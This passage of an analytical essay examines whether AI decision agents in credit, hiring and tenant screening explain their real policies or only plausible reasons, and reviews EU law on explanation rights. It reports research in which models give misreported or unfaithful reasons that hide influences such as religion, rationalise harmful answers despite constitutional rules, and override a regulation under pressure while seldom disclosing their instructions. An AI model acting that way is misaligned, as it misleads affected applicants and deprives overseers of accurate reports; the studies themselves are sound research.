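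They fit one policy to the institution's decisions and another to the model's decisions on the same cases, then compare the two with the cosine

cos θ = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_model‖)

The result is 1 if both weigh the facts in the same proportions, 0 if their weights are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Suppose the landlord's past decisions gave income a weight of 4 and a clean payment record a weight of 3, while the agent gives them 4 and 0. Then

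cos θ = (4 × 4 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 16 / 20 = 0.8

The agent ignores payment history, so an applicant with a missed phone bill could get different answers from the landlord and the agent, even though the two seem to agree closely.

Weller and Barkett took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial and described each with 45 yes-or-no features about matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the same cases. The cosine similarity between a model's feature weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 mini, and neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted its score. When the researchers described the court's fitted policy in the prompt, calling some features strong indicators and others weak, GPT-5.4 nano rose to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to just over 0.6. Models with weights closer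 to the court's also reached its verdict more often.

The credit decisions went much worse. The cosines of the five models tested lay between −0.25 and 0.06, and describing the lender's policy in the prompt raised none of them above 0.21. The models agreed with the lender on 44 to 54 per cent of a balanced set of cases, roughly what chance would produce. But each model followed a fairly regular rule of its own. Given one applicant whom a model had approved and one whom it had refused, a regression on the file correctly identified which was which more than 90 per cent of the time.

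An agent with the lender's policy in its instructions could recite that policy perfectly while its decisions followed a different one. Mahajan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they put each model's own value ranking in its instructions and told it to follow the order strictly. This did not reliably bring the models' choices into line with their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. Reciting the instructions accurately is therefore poor evidence that an agent knows or follows the rule.

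The credit data also let researchers compare what models said and did about protected attributes, whose use anti-discrimination law restricts. The lender's past decisions had given noticeable weight to sex and marital status, and to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. When the models received the lender's policy, they moved towards its weights on ordinary facts such as the applicant's checking account, but not on the protected attributes. Four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status than before. Weller and Barkett cannot tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt an arbitrary policy.

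The models also labelled how much each fact had mattered in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, and Weller and Barkett conclude that its stated and actual use of the attribute diverged. The gap is large when the model had the lender's policy, because its fitted weight on the attribute was then only 0.03. Without the policy the weight was 0.15, slightly above the lender's own 0.13 and close to the lender's weight on length of employment, so the label would have been less inaccurate. If the labels were wrong, they surprisingly overstated the model's reliance on a legally sensitive fact.

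Those labels are reports about single cases, however, and nobody asked the models to describe their overall policy. The credit study also relied mostly on small models. Its linear method, a weighted sum, misses any fact that the researchers did not record and cannot represent a rule under which a missed bill matters only if income is low. These limits distort the results more in some cases than in others. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a weighted sum explained 90 per cent of the variation in Gemini 2.0's scores for candidates. On real data with many columns, by contrast, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* tried 252 standard classifiers and found none that matched more than about 65 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's predictions.

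### Case reasons compared with the fitted policy

Researchers can also use a fitted policy to explain single decisions. If the rule is a weighted sum, each fact contributes its weight multiplied by its value in the case, and the largest contribution towards the outcome is the main reason for it. A model that could accurately report the weights in its rule could do the same arithmetic, so it should also be able to explain single cases well, at least when the rule is this simple.

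*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a decision policy to the choices on 400 problems, then tested it on 100 new ones.

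The fitted policies predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices, but the attribute a model named matched its fitted policy's main reason only 61.0 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred where two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42 per cent in those cases and 11 per cent where one attribute contributed much more than the others.

Freedman and Toni then looked at 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one the fitted policy had picked out, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the fitted policy's attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. In these cases, a simple regression was therefore better than the model's own explanation at identifying what had driven the decision. The models were fairly small (the largest open ones had 14 billion parameters),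 and the choices were artificial. Freedman and Toni also never asked the models to state their general priorities, so the study measures how well models explain single cases but not whether they describe their general rules more accurately.

### A fluent reason for every refusal

An organisation can restate a policy more easily than it can reconstruct a case. But a language model screening applicants has just read the whole file, and it can write three sentences about one applicant as easily as three about screening in general. Models are therefore more likely to give every applicant a fluent reason while the overall rule goes unexamined.

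There may be no written version of that rule to examine. A landlord who tells an agent to prefer reliable tenants has not decided how many missed bills to tolerate, so the model decides with each application. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 5.5 per cent of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4 mini rated 68 per cent, on the same files and with similar accuracy. A lender that switched from the first model to the second could end up approving about twelve times as many people without anyone having decided to change the policy, and the letters might read equally sensibly under both.

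In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found patterns in models' decisions that the models' stated reasons did not reveal. Seven models screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants, and wrote out their reasoning. Another language model suggested facts that might influence the decisions, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such fact. The researchers counted a fact as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in a consistent direction and the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

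Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would satisfy a reviewer who saw only that application. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

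One reversed decision could be chance, but chance should produce about as many reversals in each direction. A clear surplus in one direction is therefore evidence of influence, and it shows up only across many cases. In hiring, the method found that five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black people, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. It also found influences that few auditors would think to look for, such as a formal writing style in loan applications.

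Some of these results may be partly artefacts, because rewriting an application can change more than the intended fact. An unmentioned influence may also be legitimate. Grok 4.1 Fast openly discussed applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did, so such omissions are not inevitable. The study examined the models' reasoning rather than letters to applicants, but a letter based on that reasoning would leave out the same influences.

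### Which pattern fits the evidence better

So far, the evidence does not show that models describe their general rules more accurately than their decisions in single cases. The BNY researchers' result suggested that they do, because their models named the facts that mattered overall much more reliably than the facts that mattered in a particular match. But averaging makes general descriptions look more accurate, since errors in separate answers cancel out. Plunkett and colleagues averaged up to ten replies for each character, and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24. A regulator who asks an agent about its policy once gets a single reply, whose errors are not averaged out. The reasons models give for single cases are imperfect, but Mayne and colleagues found that they help observers predict similar decisions.

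The opposite pattern fits the evidence better. Arcuschin and colleagues observed its two main parts together: plausible reasons in single cases, and a regularity across cases that those reasons seldom mentioned. They could not observe whether anyone would look for that regularity, which depends on the deployer, who could estimate the agent's policy from stored files and outcomes. The predicted pattern could still arise if a deployer forbids specific answers or if training discourages them, but no model in these experiments faced a complaining applicant or was told to withhold its reasons.

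Few studies test whether models can describe their general rules and explain single cases on the same decisions. Plunkett and colleagues asked models how much weight they gave each factor but not why they made a particular choice, while Freedman and Toni did the reverse. A direct comparison would involve asking one model for both and scoring its answers against the same policy fitted to its decisions. The model would answer each question once, since an applicant or a regulator would receive only one reply.

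## What could teach an AI agent to separate general reasons from individual decisions?

Although models can already give specific reasons for single decisions, training or instructions could make a deployed agent more inclined to defend a rule than to explain a case. This could plausibly happen in six ways, which need different remedies. For example, a landlord can delete an instruction in a minute but can't easily undo a habit that the developer trained into the model.

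### Official prose in the training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Organisations publish their policies and codes of conduct, but they send each refusal letter to one person, and few of those letters reach the internet with the case file attached. The training text therefore probably contains far more defences of rules than accurate accounts of single decisions. Many of the letters it does contain may resemble those of the Dutch tax office, which told parents that their documents were incomplete without saying which ones. A model that imitates such letters will give generic reasons for individual decisions.

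This story is plausible but has little direct evidence. The closest finding is about decisions rather than explanations. In *Judge AI* (2026), language models decided appeals. The newer models almost always upheld the earlier judgment when precedent favoured doing so, however sympathetic the defendant was, but their decisions varied more when precedent favoured overturning it. The study suggests that the models may have learned this leaning from legal text, since courts uphold the earlier judgment in the great majority of appeals. If so, the models learned an institution's habits from the record of its decisions, and they could also learn how it writes letters.

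By imitating people, an agent could also learn the form of their explanations without learning to connect its own explanations to what it does. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents play a game that 764 people had already played. Players chose among nine locations, and those that paid more carried a higher risk of a predator attack. They played alone at first, then in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result, and each player then divided the credit or blame between the two.

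People claimed more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents did the same, but by only 0.03. People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to an insignificant −0.04 once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's view of who deserved the credit therefore indicated almost nothing about how much it had taken its partner into account.

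The agents' accounts did track their behaviour in one respect. Like people, they accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. The human correlation was also weak, and all the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with their attitude to risk set in the prompt. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. Their results fit the imitation explanation, but the study did not test how the agents came to assign blame as they did.

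If imitation does cause the gap, nobody intended it. It may also be fairly easy to correct, because the training text contains good explanations as well as bad letters, and a deployer can ask the agent to follow the good ones.

### Raters who cannot check the reasons

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on preferences. People compare its answers, or a reward model (a program that predicts their ratings) scores them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Someone who rates a refusal letter can tell whether it is clear, polite and sensible, but she can't see what caused the decision, so she will reward a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

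Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks to expose this problem. In one, Llama 3.1 8B was given algebra problems with a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. When the researchers replaced that solution with one from an unrelated problem, the model's accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, so it had evidently been using the solution. But the share of answers that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points between the two versions.

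Ferreira and colleagues then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of answers that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The reward model gave correct answers high scores but marked them down if they disclosed breaking the instruction.

The other task was to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, without relying on stereotypes about occupations. Picking the highest-scoring answers raised the share of stereotyped choices from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the occupation rose less, from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had similar effects. In seven of eight comparisons, the model relied more on the forbidden information, but its admissions of doing so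 did not increase as much.

The pronoun task is clearer evidence than the algebra task, where some of the improvement was legitimate. There, the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The models were also small, and they left out the forbidden information even before the reward model influenced them. Preference training therefore seems to strengthen an existing weakness. It could also strengthen this weakness in a tenant-screening agent whose landlord wants reliable tenants but forbids it to consider nationality. If nationality influenced a refusal, a letter that blamed the applicant's income would get a better rating than one that admitted the influence.

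It is less clear that preference training would make an agent vague. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites research showing that users tend to favour fluent, agreeable answers, and that how much people like a style of explanation does not predict how well they decide with it. A refused applicant would probably give "did not meet our criteria" a low rating. Raters like her would push an agent towards specific, confident reasons that may be false. This is closer to the opposite pattern, in which every case gets a fluent reason.

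Rewarding reasons for looking acceptable can also change the reasons a model gives without changing its conduct.

### Rewards for well-supported reasons

A developer can improve on this by checking each reason against the evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, did so for agents that chose between options such as insurance policies and gave reasons that cited items in a file. Some of the items were manipulative, such as a false claim that only a few places remained. The reward for each reply was

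*R* = −1 + (2 − *η*)*D* + *ηF*

where *D* is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, *F* is the average support for the stated reasons on a scale from 0 to 1, and *η* was 0.5. A right decision with fully supported reasons earned 1, and a right decision with unsupported reasons earned 0.5. A wrong decision earned at most −0.5, however good its reasons were.

Because *F* is an average, an agent can raise it by saying less. Suppose it gives four reasons, three with a support score of 1 and one with a score of 0.4. Then

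*F* = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.85

If the agent leaves out the weakest reason, *F* rises to 1, even if that reason decided the case.

In the experiment, training made the reasons both more accurate and fewer. Across three small open models, *F* rose from 46–71 per cent to 91–99 per cent, while the average number of reasons per reply fell from 3.35–3.70 to 2.33–2.85. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a better choice of evidence and partly to the models leaving out claims with weaker support. They call *F* faithfulness, but it measures whether the file supports a reason, not whether the reason drove the decision.

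A wrong decision can also come with well-supported reasons. Huang and colleagues found this in 19 of 100 replies they sampled from one trained model. In one case, the agent had to say whether the evidence supported a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. It quoted a genuine statement that the decision had relied only on authorised evidence, then concluded that the claim was supported, although the file refuted it. A reviewer who checked only the quotation would have missed the error. An equivalent letter to a refused tenant would list true facts from her file that don't justify the refusal.

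These models learned to drop weak reasons because doing so earned more reward. The same pressure could lead them to leave out the detail an applicant needs, though it would not necessarily make them defend the general policy.

### Documents that tell a model how to behave

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. A model trained to reason from such a document learns principles it can cite, and citing one may be easier than working out what caused a particular decision.

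In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three invented constitutions. All three contained the same five rules, which included favouring America and preferring six listed cheeses to six others. One gave no reasons for the rules. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from America's interests.

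After training, the models made much the same choices, almost always picking the listed cheese over the others and an American company over a foreign one. But when the researchers asked why, each model's explanation matched its own document. The model whose constitution assigned the rules cited that constitution, while the one whose rules were based on America's interests cited benefits to America.

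Part of the training rewarded models for giving the assigned reason for a choice. When a question asked why, another language model judged the answer and failed it if it gave a different reason, gave no reason or avoided the question. The judge had only the answer, so it could not check whether the assigned reason had produced the choice. "My constitution says so" may be a fair account of how a model came to like Colby cheese, but the researchers did not test whether American jobs influenced the model that mentioned them.

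The judge also marked answers down for citing the rules when nobody had asked for a reason. These models learned to act on the rules without mentioning them and to give the official reason when asked. A tenant-screening agent trained this way might not mention its rules until an applicant complained, then answer her by citing the document. This was one experiment, and it does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic train their models the same way.

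Khursheed and colleagues next rewarded the models for answering dangerous requests posed as maths problems, which broke the rule against causing harm. The constitutions slowed the shift towards harmful answers but did not prevent it, and by the end the models gave them about as often as a gpt-oss-20b that had received the same rewards but no constitution. The models with a constitution argued in their reasoning before 92 per cent of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the model without one.

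This is decoupling of a sort, because the rule still appeared in the models' reasoning after it had stopped controlling their behaviour. The researchers deliberately rewarded violations to produce it, so the experiment shows what conflicting training can do but not how often deployed models reason this way. In the landlord's agent, it would be a learned tendency that changing the instructions might not remove. In this experiment, even putting the constitution in the prompt did not restore the models' earlier refusals.

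A good explanation can cite both a written rule and the facts of the case. An agent is more likely to leave out the facts when the document guiding it contains broad values such as fairness, which fit many different outcomes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts a model that applies such values directly with one that reasons from example cases, much as lawyers use precedents. It argues that the examples make the values more specific, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Examples could also improve explanations, because an agent that worked from past applications could name the one it had treated as most similar, and the applicant could then point out the differences.

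### Orders from the deployer

A deployer worried about lawsuits, or about applicants who game the checks, may also tell its agent to stay vague. The agent needs to learn nothing beyond how to follow instructions, and the landlord gets the same control over disclosure that predicts decoupling in human organisations.

An instruction can require a detailed explanation and still conceal an important fact. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a research prompt that tells a model its earlier loan decision was wrong and asks it to reassess the application. If the model refuses the loan, it must list the main reasons in plain language and suggest specific steps the applicant can take. But the message must read like an initial evaluation and give no hint that it corrects an earlier one. A refused applicant would receive a helpful, specific letter but never learn that the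 same system had first approved her, which would be very useful to know if she wanted to appeal.

Instructions can affect the decision as well as the letter. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked which of five suppliers to buy printer toner from. Two suppliers had an environmental certificate and charged $5,200 and $5,800. The other three charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered faster. A note from the legal department mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without the certificate.

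In some runs, the prompt also contained a message from the procurement director, who authorised the agent to use whichever supplier made most sense and offered to handle any compliance questions. In others, it contained a board policy that made cutting costs the top priority. When the prompt mentioned no fine, the models chose a certified supplier about 70 per cent of the time on average. That fell to 17 per cent with the director's message and to 5 per cent with the board's policy.

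The board's policy told agents to count fines as part of the cost, and not to let a fine override a saving if the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of complying. It did not tell them to ignore the regulation. Complying cost $2,400 more than the cheapest option. In one version, the legal note warned that breaking the regulation would probably lead to a $7,200 fine, so the certified supplier was cheaper on those figures. Even so, five of the 12 models chose a certified supplier in at most 4 per cent of cases. They followed the policy's emphasis on saving money but not the calculation it prescribed, so quoting the policy would not have explained their decisions.

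Okamoto and colleagues never asked the agents whether they still endorsed the regulation, so the study can't show that agents defend a rule in general while breaking it in practice. It does show that the agents rarely concealed the conflict. Across all the experiments, 96 per cent of the 6,743 recommendations that broke the regulation mentioned it, mostly to say why the agent was overriding it. The other 4 per cent mentioned only matters such as price and delivery. Most of the replies would therefore have told an employee that there was a regulation to ask about.

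These agents may be less open in letters to outsiders, since here they were talking to colleagues. The legal note in the tests with the director and the board also announced the regulation without telling the agent to obey it, which made the regulation easier to set aside. When the note said the regulation required certified suppliers, and the prompt mentioned neither a fine nor pressure from managers, ten of the 12 models complied every time.

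The agents were much less open about their standing instructions. In another experiment, their prompt included an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, and employees then pressed them to choose an uncertified supplier. When agents gave in, they mentioned that instruction in only 3.3 per cent of their replies. Likewise, a refused applicant may get a letter that includes the landlord's published rule but not his private instructions to the agent.

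A deployer can also train discretion into an agent. In the other half of *Loyal Agents*, agents negotiated for a client while a second model tried to infer the client's private information from their replies. The reward was

*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*

where *U* measures how much a reply advanced the client's task and *L* is the share of private information it revealed, weighted by sensitivity. Training cut the share revealed by Llama 3.1 8B from 37 to 6 per cent, and its replies also served the client slightly better.

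The trained agents tended to respond with a question and seldom refused to answer. In one test, a leasing office asked a prospective tenant's agent when she needed to sign and whether she was considering other flats. The agent replied with questions about the flat's size, its furnishings and the next steps in the application, and never revealed her deadline or her limit of $2,850 a month. A landlord could train an agent to protect his screening criteria in the same way. If an applicant asked it why she had been refused, it might respond with a friendly question about which documents she would like to add.

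Huang and colleagues did not intend their method for that purpose. They excluded information that the law requires people to disclose, and they treat truthfulness as a condition of loyalty. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1 per cent contained false or misleading statements, with similar rates before and after training. But whoever trains an agent decides what counts as private, and a deployer could include the reasons for a refusal. Training would then turn the deployer's order into a learned tendency that would persist after someone deleted the prompt.

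### One program decides and another writes the letter

Sometimes the agent that writes the letter can't explain why the applicant was refused, because another agent made the decision. Suppose one of the landlord's agents screens applications and passes only "refused, payment history" to a second agent, which also has the full screening policy. The second agent can explain the policy in detail but has almost no information about the case. The system's design is then enough to produce the predicted pattern, without any training or secrecy.

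According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), lenders are reluctant to give up scoring models that are harder to interpret but predict defaults much better than simpler ones. A growing body of research therefore proposes using a language model to turn SHAP's estimates into prose, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did in their test. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent explanation with no basis in those estimates can be more persuasive than the correct one. Some systems try to prevent such explanations by giving the language model only the few most important facts and forbidding it to invent numbers.

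Such a system can write an excellent letter when it has good information. Van den Bulck and colleagues reproduce one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a loan applicant. It gave the estimated credit risk as 70 per cent, above the 25 per cent limit for approval. It said the main reason was the applicant's requested repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. A low checking account balance also counted against the application, while the applicant's credit history counted in its favour. The letter matched the information Claude had received in every respect the researchers measured. It could still mislead if SHAP had misjudged the scoring model, the weakness Babic and Cohen pointed out.

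The quality of the letter depends heavily on what the deciding component passes on. Arunkumar tested three small open models on explaining refusals produced by fixed rules. When the models had the rules and had to tell people exactly what to change, only 25 to 34 per cent of their explanations cited enough facts to make a reversal possible. When the prompt also listed every reason for the refusal, the average was 95 per cent. A deployer whose software already records those reasons can easily add them to the prompt.

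Longer chains of agents create more opportunities to lose information. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents lose context when they hand work to each other and treat compressed summaries as authoritative. Liu proposes measuring the problems each handover creates, including lost detail, drift in meaning, and the work of checking the result. In simulations and trials with real agents, systems that copied human teams often did worse when their handovers lost information, while systems in which agents worked from a shared record did better. None of these trials involved refusal letters, but the remedy would suit them. The agent that writes the letter should be able to read the file and the decision record, not just a summary.

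### Pressures towards specific reasons

Developers can train models to report what influenced them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the counterfactual test into a reward. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, the model might be asked why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer from being helpful to taking credit. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned the inserted word when that word had changed the answer, or omitted the word when it had not.

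The researchers measured success by the correlation between the word's influence and its appearance in the explanation. Suppose a word changes 50 of 100 answers, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would score 0. Training raised the scores of two small open models from near 0 to as high as 0.664, and to as high as 0.691 on question sets they had not trained on.

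Cheah and colleagues also used a simpler method, training the models on labelled examples to predict whether a word would change their answers. The predictions became good, with a correlation of more than 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention those words in their explanations, even when the researchers asked them to explain their decisions. The ability to recognise an influence is therefore separate from the habit of disclosing it, and an agent that gives a vague reason may lack only the habit.

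Disclosure training also transferred poorly from one kind of influence to another. Of the two models trained on inserted words, only Llama 3.1 8B got any better at disclosing the influence of phrases that expressed a user's bias. Training on those phrases did not help either model disclose the influence of inserted words. An agent that has learned to disclose that a missed phone bill influenced its decision might still not disclose that an applicant's surname did.

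Ferreira and colleagues addressed the same problem by changing the reward model's input. They added whether the forbidden information had changed the answer, so that the reward model could give lower scores to explanations that hid this. In their two tasks, the language model then gave fewer misleading explanations.

Training can make general statements more accurate too. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its answers comply with the rule it says it follows, and penalises generic refusals that the rule does not call for. Unlike the trained self-reports of Plunkett and colleagues, this method can change the model's behaviour as well as its description of that behaviour. But a decision can comply with a stated rule without having been made because of it. Training only for this kind of consistency might therefore make models better at describing their policies but no better at explaining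 individual decisions.

Customers are a weaker safeguard. A deployer may lose business if it ignores customers who want reasons, which is presumably why the loan prompt asks for plain reasons and practical steps. But applicants usually can't tell a true reason from a merely plausible one, so an agent rewarded for satisfying them would be rewarded for giving either.

Regulators and courts can require a letter to give the actual reasons for a decision, even if the recipient would be satisfied with less. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, American lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons. If the lender uses a credit scoring system, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and no principal reason may be left out. Otherwise, a lender could give an innocent reason for a refusal that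 depended on race or sex. If the agent writing the letter is told only that the application was refused, it could meet this requirement only by luck.

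## Does the law require an explanation of the system or of the decision?

European Union law now requires some explanation of both the system and the decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether a refused applicant could demand more than a general description of the system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled that she can also ask how the system used her data to reach its result. But this right covers only some decisions, and it may not apply to a landlord who uses an AI agent.

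### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It puts duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the case of the flat, that is the landlord, even if another company supplies the agent. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the provisions that matter here:

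- Articles 13 and 14 make the controller inform people when it collects their data from them or obtains it elsewhere. If it makes solely automated decisions, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information when they ask for it, along with a copy of their data.
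- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can have a human step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.
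- Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists safeguards for such decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Only the recital mentions explaining a decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves. The binding articles refer to "the logic involved", which could mean how the system works in general or why it refused a particular person.

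### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued for the general reading in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They distinguished explanations of how a system functions, such as its criteria and general structure, from explanations of a specific decision, such as the weight it gave to one person's facts. They also distinguished explanations a controller can give before a decision from those it can give only afterwards.

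Wachter and her colleagues then looked for a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Recital 71 is not legally binding. Article 22 lists the safeguards a controller must provide but omits explanation, and the omission looks deliberate because the European Parliament had proposed including it. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15 applies after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences". They concluded that Article 15 probably requires the same general information.

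On this reading, the landlord could tell every applicant that his agent considers income, employment and payment history, and that a poor record may lead to refusal. He would not have to tell the applicant with the missed phone bill about the bill, however often she asked.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who is usually not an expert, and that it should at least help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. She can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion the same year, arguing for a right to "legibility".

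Selbst and Powles also doubted that the system and the decision are separate. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who knows its full logic and the applicant's data can work out why it refused her. This is a good argument about a program that refuses everyone with a missed bill, but it is much weaker for an agent instructed to prefer reliable tenants, because the applicant could read the instruction and her whole file and still not know how the phone bill affected the agent's decision.

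Much of the disagreement was about method. Wachter and her colleagues relied on the text and its drafting history, while Selbst and Powles relied more on the right's purpose. Neither side thought general descriptions gave people everything they needed. Later in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. They recommended this as good practice, whether or not the GDPR required it.

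### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 covers decisions, so a company could try to avoid it by claiming it only supplies information. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and pointed out that the lender had made the decision.

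The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to the summary in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), this applies if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the credit bureau would have owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the bureau had produced the score.

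### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the same court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the judgment as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, through an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. When she asked about the assessment, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the CJEU's account, that score indicated very good credit. An Austrian court had already found that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

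CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15 required this much disclosure.

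The CJEU did not adopt the list, but it recognised a right to an explanation. Under Article 15, a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. The court described this as a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result of the decision. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The court also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15. The recital did not need to be binding for this purpose, because Article 15 is.

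The judgment also gives some guidance on what an adequate explanation looks like:

- It must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula does not qualify, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
- The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them.
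- The controller cannot refuse because the system is too complex.
- For a profile like CK's, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, but the judgment offers it as one possibility and does not require it.

The words "actually applied" matter most for distinguishing a faithful explanation from one that only sounds acceptable. Dun & Bradstreet's account to CK did not match what happened to her. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the result that lost her the contract, and why that result differed from the score it sent her. This would be hard to reconcile with the approach that Babic and Cohen attribute to Gillian Hadfield, under which a bank may cite a legitimate reason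 even if a different one decided the outcome.

The judgment is less helpful on how CK could check whether an explanation was true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if controllers could give incorrect information. The CJEU replied that CK could check her own data under another part of Article 15, but it did not say that the explanation must contain enough information for her to verify it. The expert's list of other people's scores would have let her verify it, and might also have shown whether the agency applied the same rule to everyone.

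If the controller believes that an explanation would disclose other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

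### The landlord's letter after the judgment

If the flat is in the EU and the agent refused the applicant without human involvement, the refusal should qualify as a decision with significant effects. Recital 71 gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples of such decisions, and CK's case was about a phone contract for only €10.

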